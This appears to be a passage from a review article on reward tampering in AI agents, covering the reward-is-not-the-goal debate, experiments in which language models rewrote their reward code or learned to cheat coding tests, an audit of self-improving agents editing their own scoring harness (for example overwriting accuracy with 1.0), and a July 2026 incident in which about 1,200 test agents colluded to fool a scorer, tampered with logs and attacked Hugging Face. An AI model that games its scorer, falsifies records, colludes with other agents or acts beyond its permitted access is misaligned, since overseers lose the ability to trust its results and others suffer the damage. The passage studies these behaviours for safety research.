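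The video game example shows that a flexible agent must learn from signals about success, but not that it values those signals. Someone who loves a game also watches the score to learn the rules, but painting a higher number on the screen would spoil the game for them. Turner's argument is also incomplete, because an agent that takes on many different tasks cannot rely on one fixed correlate of reward, such as trash in the can. What its training tasks have most in common may be that a grader approved the result. Turner conceded that training on a broad range of tasks might therefore strengthen thoughts about reward.

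The dispute is therefore partly empirical. An agent that seeks reward and one with a habit that usually earns it behave alike until getting more reward requires breaking the habit, so the useful evidence comes from cases where a system could get the score without doing the task.

### Experiments on trained models

In several experiments already described, language models learned to exploit a flawed source of reward, including models that graded their own summaries and others that won approval from simulated users. These exploits earned reward during training, so ordinary reinforcement explains them, and the models need not have planned for reward. A harder test is whether a model tampers when tampering has never earned it reward.

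Denison and colleagues (2024) at the AI company Anthropic ran such a test in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*. They trained language models on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious misbehaviour. Early tasks rewarded flattery, which exploits a weakness in the judge. In a later task, the model could alter a checklist to make unfinished work look complete, which feeds the reward process false input. Finally, the models worked in a setting they had not trained on, where they could access the code that computed their reward. Some rewrote the code, which is reward function tampering in the strict sense.

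The models tampered with their reward very rarely. Accounts of the experiment give between 8 and 45 cases in about 33,000 trials, or 0.14% at most. Training the models not to misbehave in the early tasks reduced the tampering but did not eliminate it.

Since the models had never earned reward by editing that code, training cannot have instilled that exact habit. Something more general carried over from the earlier tasks, perhaps a willingness to pass checks by any available means. But a reward optimizer in Turner's sense would have edited the code reliably, and these models did so in fewer than 0.2% of trials. The experiment also led the models towards tampering one step at a time, so this rate is weak evidence about models trained without such a curriculum.

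MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, studied what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They gave a model information about dishonest ways to pass coding tests, then trained it in coding environments from the company's own training process where those methods worked. The model learned to exploit the tests and also began to misbehave in unrelated situations, for example by going along with malicious requests or sabotaging code. When the training instructions presented the cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

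The cheating itself is a reinforced habit. The effect of the instructions is more informative for the dispute, because models that earned reward in the same way developed different dispositions. This fits Turner's view that reward strengthens whatever computations produced the behaviour, and that a designer cannot infer the resulting goals from the reward function. The result is less reassuring about safety, since the disposition that spread in the first version was worse than a simple interest in reward.

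### Agents that rewrite their own scoring code

Some newer systems improve by editing their *harness*, the program that runs a language model on tasks, supplies its tools and often scores and records the results. Such a system proposes changes, runs each changed version on a set of tasks and keeps the versions that do well. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) examined published records from four of these systems and from ScientistOne, an automated research system that edits its working files but does not evolve its harness.

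Wang and colleagues classify each suspect edit by the part of the process it affects and by the obligation it violates, such as keeping accurate records or staying within permitted access. In one of their examples, a large, mostly harmless change contains two lines that replace the measured accuracy with 1.0 before the program saves it. They used GPT 5.6 Luna, an OpenAI language model, for the audit.

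| System | Iterations with a suspect edit | Suspect edits per iteration | Carried by the final best version | Where they concentrate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Unknown | Running the agent (42%) |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 | Scoring (38%) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 | Record keeping (30%) |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 | Scoring (59%) |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 | Running the agent (41%) |

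To check the auditor, they had another model plant tampering edits in real changes, each paired with a harmless edit at the same place that served the same apparent purpose. Luna found 74.9% of the planted tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits. If a clean iteration contained three edits as suspicious-looking as these harmless ones, and Luna's mistakes were independent, it would flag the iteration 18% of the time, which equals AFlow's entire rate in the table. With ten such edits, the figure would be 48%. Ordinary edits probably look less suspicious than ones designed as decoys, and Luna also misses real tampering, so the true rates could be higher or lower than the reported ones. The large differences between systems are more reliable than any single percentage.

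The category is also wider than reward tampering. It includes edits that overwrite a score, which change the process that produces it, but also edits to files outside the permitted area, which may not affect the score at all. In HyperAgents, 59% of the suspect edits concern scoring, so a large share of the findings at least involve the part of the system where reward tampering would occur.

When labeling an edit, Wang and colleagues deliberately ignore what the model intended and whether the edit raised the score. This makes the audit more objective, but it also means that the results are not evidence of planning for reward, since a programmer's careless shortcut would get the same label. Suspect edits can also spread without any plan. In HyperAgents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, some suspect edits from the first ten iterations were still present in the best version 80 to 100 iterations later.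 A false score could cause that, since the system keeps whatever appears to do well. Inheritance alone could also cause it, because each version starts from its parent's code, faults included. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing how often suspect and clean versions survive.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, but the newer systems test whether a change is an improvement instead of proving it. If the rewritten harness computes or records its own test result, the new version is judged by its own standard. This is the hedonistic way of valuing a modification, and it favours an edit that simply records a score of 1.0. Scoring each new version with a copy of the old evaluation code that it cannot access would protect against such edits, as a current reward function does, provided the old code is sound.

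### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI and two independent research firms published their findings on 26 August, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they learned in six days at OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, joined them as a contractor. OpenAI supplied about $400,000 in computing credits but did not pay them, according to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*.

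The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity challenges with an automated scorer. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 of them, in separate test environments, exchanged messages on an unauthorised board. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the report, writes that within four hours agents had a cheat that worked across the challenges. They then spent days working together to make the scorer accept cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. Much of the discussion was about challenges the agents thought were impossible. According to the investigators, the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work and "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer".

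An agent can deceive a scorer by exploiting flaws in its rules or by feeding it false information, which is input tampering. Falsifying logs is an attempt at input tampering if the scorer relies on them. The published findings on motive concern understanding and deceiving the scorer, and they do not show that agents replaced the scorer with one of their own.

Of all the evidence, this comes closest to the behaviour that Cohen and colleagues predicted. The agents spent several days investigating the source of the score, which is hard to describe as a reflex. However, planning to pass a scorer is not necessarily planning for reward. OpenAI was testing these models, and a test score need not lead to any update of the network. An agent that had learned in training that success means passing the automated check would act the same way, and it would be pursuing a correlate of reward, as Turner's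 account allows.

The incident also does not involve the choice in Turner's definition. If a challenge is impossible, the agent cannot complete it without a pass, and can only choose between a dishonest pass and an honest failure. The agents' conduct does, however, count against the hope that training had taught them to value the solution itself, because an agent that cared about solving the challenge would gain nothing by fooling the scorer.

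Cohen doubts that tampering would benefit an agent that cannot prevent people from intervening, because they would notice and shut it down. He therefore expects a long-term planner without that power to behave well. The July agents also lacked that power but misbehaved, perhaps because they misjudged the risk or cared only about passing the challenge in front of them. Under either explanation, agents can tamper well before they are capable enough for Cohen's argument to apply.

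### What could count as a current reward function

Three parts of a language-model agent might play the role of the current reward function, though none matches it fully. The most obvious is the reward function used in training, but the model does not compute or consult it when choosing an action. Changing that function after training would not affect the model until someone trained it again.

The dispositions that training leaves in the network are a better match for the current reward function. They determine which results the system works towards, and Turner's robot protects them when it leaves the button alone. But a designer cannot write them down as R(S; Θ) or correct them by changing a parameter. They also may not rank outcomes consistently, and the same model may solve one problem honestly and cheat on the next.

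The stated task and its scorer come closest to a current reward function in one practical respect, because a person can replace them at any time. A model that receives a new instruction will usually work on the new task, much as a TI-ignoring agent adopts whatever reward function it now has. But in July the agents were told to solve the challenges and worked on the scorer instead, so an instruction does not determine the standard the system acts on.

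Language-model agents thus have a current standard in a loose sense, but ordinarily no current reward function of the kind in Everitt and colleagues' theorems. The designer of a planner can make it score futures with Θₖ and ignore later changes. In a trained language model, both the standard and the way the model anticipates changes to it come from training, so the designer can encourage the TI-ignoring pattern but cannot install it. The diagrams still describe what the training process rewards, which is how Farquhar and colleagues use them for MONA. The diagrams also apply to any explicit scoring code around the model, such as the harness of a self-improving system, where a designer can choose which version of the code evaluates the next one.
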